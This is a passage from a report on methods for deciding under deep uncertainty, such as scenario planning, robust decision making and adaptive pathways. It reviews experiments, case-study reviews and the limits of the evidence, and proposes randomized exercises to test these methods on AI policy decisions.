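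Even the wording of the instructions can matter. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, gave 264 online participants diagrams of the causes that drive house prices and COVID-19 deaths. Each participant then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked some people for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. They showed everyone the current median British house price, about £264,000. With a simple diagram, the gap between the high and low estimates averaged:

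| Word in the instructions | Average gap between high and low house prices |
|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 |

With a more complex diagram, the gaps for "probable" and "plausible" were almost the same, and the gap for "surprising" was still by far the widest. For COVID-19 deaths, the difference between "plausible" and "probable" was not statistically significant.

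In robust decision making, analysts test plans against "plausible" futures. If participants take "plausible" to mean "fairly likely", they may leave out the futures that would do most damage to the plan. Asking for surprising futures is an easy remedy. But the people in the experiment were not experts and took about 20 minutes, and the experiment measured how wide their estimates were and did not test any decision. A wider range is an improvement only if the narrower one would have left out what actually happened.

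Researchers have also tested scenario discovery, the step in which an algorithm searches for what a plan's failures have in common. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers. Tests on people are a necessary check on the algorithms' statistical scores because people have to understand the resulting scenarios. But researchers have mostly built their own test cases, which makes evaluations hard to compare.

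### Two methods on one river

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applied both methods to the Waas, the imaginary river that McPhail and colleagues later used to compare robustness metrics. The 20 possible measures included higher dikes, side channels that give the river more room, earlier evacuation and floating houses.

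For robust decision making, the researchers first simulated 5,000 futures without any new policy. Flood damage over a century exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them, and 91 per cent of those 972 combined severe climate change with growing towns. The researchers then tested several measures and refined the best ones over three rounds into an adaptive plan. The government would raise the dikes to withstand a one-in-500-year flood, then a one-in-1,000-year flood if long spells of low river flow suggested severe climate change. The adaptive plan had lower costs, less damage and fewer deaths than the fixed plans.

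For adaptive pathways, they used an algorithm to search for good sequences of up to three measures, along with rules for when to move from one to the next. The algorithm tested candidates 1,000 times, each time in 200 futures, and found eleven good pathways. The resulting maps showed how long each measure would last. Small side channels would be enough for only a few years, while higher dikes would last 50 to 75 years, after which the government could strengthen them or build floating houses.

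Kwakkel and colleagues concluded that the methods complement each other, because pathways offer a natural way to deal over time with the weaknesses that robust decision making finds. They also found that robust decision making leaves many choices to the analyst, and that early choices affect the result. They tested only about a dozen plans with it and chose to concentrate on dikes, so they never tried floating houses. The comparison partly reflects the search algorithm used for pathways, though, because analysts can also add automated search to robust decision making.

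Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Two teams compared robust decision making with info-gap theory, which measures how far the future can depart from a best estimate before a plan stops being good enough, and found that the two methods gave fairly similar answers. A comparison with an economic optimisation method from the British water industry gave quite different answers. Another team found substantial differences between info-gap theory and robust optimisation, which searches for plans that are not very sensitive to the uncertain inputs.

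The choice of method can therefore change the plan, but these comparisons can't show which plan is better. Robust plans tend to score higher when analysts measure robustness, and optimised plans tend to score higher when analysts judge them on the best estimate. The Waas is a fictional river, so its plans can't be tested against real floods.

### Who uses the methods

Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, reviewed 37 case studies of the methods in water, energy, transport, telecommunications and waste. They judged the methods effective at producing plans that deal with a range of deep uncertainties. Some studies also considered institutional factors such as laws and political pressures, but most overlooked the organisation that had to carry out the plan and the individuals who had to make the choice. A plan may go unused if it doesn't fit an agency's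 procedures and budget, or if officials prefer to rely on what they already know.

The review was limited to cases that had been written up. If a water company tried one of these methods, found it confusing and went back to forecasts, it probably didn't publish a case study. To find out how often the methods help, reviewers would need a list of every attempt, including abandoned ones.

Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) report in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that practical use of these methods remains limited, partly because planners can't easily find the software and guidance. They asked a mailing list of more than 1,400 researchers and practitioners for contributions, added some of their own, and catalogued 28 guides and other resources and 16 software tools. The guides lean towards introductions and water management, and few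 explain in technical detail how to apply a particular method. A ministry that wanted to apply the methods to AI would have to do much of the work itself.

Poor guidance is only one possible reason for slow adoption. Planners may also have decided that the benefits don't justify the effort, since a study like the one on the Colorado River takes years. But on a large project, even a tiny improvement can repay the cost. A £10 million study for a £20 billion flood barrier would break even if it saved 0.05 per cent of the budget.

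Few, Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2023) recommended that analysts who apply these methods to transformative change pay more attention to structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about how the system works. This recommendation applies especially to AI, for which nobody has a trusted model.

### Evidence from results

Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits, but they point out that stronger companies may simply be more likely to use it. In an invented example where scenario planning has no effect, 60 of 100 strong companies use it, and so do 20 of 100 weak ones. The strong companies earn 12 per cent a year and the weak ones 4 per cent. Users then earn 10 per cent on average and the others about 6.7 per cent, so the method seems to add more than 3 percentage points. Any study of strategic planning has the same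 problem if it only compares companies that plan with companies that don't.

The evidence for planning from an end state is no stronger. The British and South African backcasting studies described earlier both ended before anyone could see whether the plans worked. Participants in the Tyndall team's study listed what had to be in place by 2015, so someone could now check whether those steps happened. But even if they all did, Britain might have taken them without the exercise, and no one can observe what it would have done if it had planned from forecasts instead.

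Long horizons make it harder to tell whether these methods improve decisions. The people who wrote the Thames plan will not see most of its results. A good decision can also turn out badly, and hedges look wasteful whenever the danger doesn't arrive, so one result is weak evidence about a method. If a method raised the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 decisions made with it, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Governments make few decisions as large as whether to join an AI moratorium.

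The AI strategies that borrow from these methods are also very new. Sullivan and Feldman published their eight worlds in 2026, so it is too early to judge the results of any policy based on them.

### A fair test on AI decisions

Researchers could run scored exercises in which chance decides how each team plans. A test of this kind might have five steps:

1. Recruit officials, company staff and analysts, and randomly assign them to teams.
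2. Randomly assign each team a planning method: working back from an end state, testing plans against many futures, writing an adaptive plan with triggers, or discussing the problem without a set method. Give every team the same information, time and quality of coaching.
3. Have each team spend a fixed budget on AI measures over several rounds, with new evidence arriving between rounds.
4. Ask a separate group to write the futures in advance and keep them secret. Some should contain events that nobody mentioned to the teams.
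5. Rewrite the plans in a common format, so that judges can't tell which method produced them, and score every plan in every future.

The last team is needed as a control because a day of careful discussion may help people as much as any method does. Phadnis and colleagues could not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the method in the workshops they studied.

The researchers would have to announce their scoring rules beforehand and report several scores, including the average, the worst result and the largest regret. Otherwise they could decide which plan wins by choosing the measure, a problem that also arises in the dispute over robustness. They should also score the plans under several sets of values.

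The choice of futures could bias the test just as much. In the invented example of three AI plans, the ordinary adaptive plan narrowly beat the end-state plan when fast progress came with a warning, but lost heavily when harm came suddenly. Test designers who wrote mostly futures with clear warnings would favour adaptive teams without meaning to, so they should report results for each kind of future separately. Before the test, each side could also predict where its method would do best. Supporters of end-state planning, for example, might expect to win when the most important preparations take years.

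A test like this would need about 64 teams in each group, or 256 across all four, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two methods. RAND's whole series of AI exercises had 52 sessions. To save money, researchers could start with students or online volunteers and then repeat the most promising comparison with officials.

Exercises would still miss some of what makes real decisions hard, because a team that halts an imaginary AI project loses only points, not the customers a company loses when it halts a real one. The test could include rounds in which teams lose many points by keeping to a trigger, but it would probably still overestimate how often people follow through in practice.

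A government could also test planning methods on smaller real decisions. Suppose 40 public agencies are about to introduce AI agents. The government could randomly choose 20 to write adaptive plans with triggers, let the others plan as usual, and compare accidents, costs and delays after two years. A trial this small would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations, and the agencies would be managing ordinary risks rather than superintelligence. But they would face the consequences of their plans, and the results would arrive in years instead of decades.
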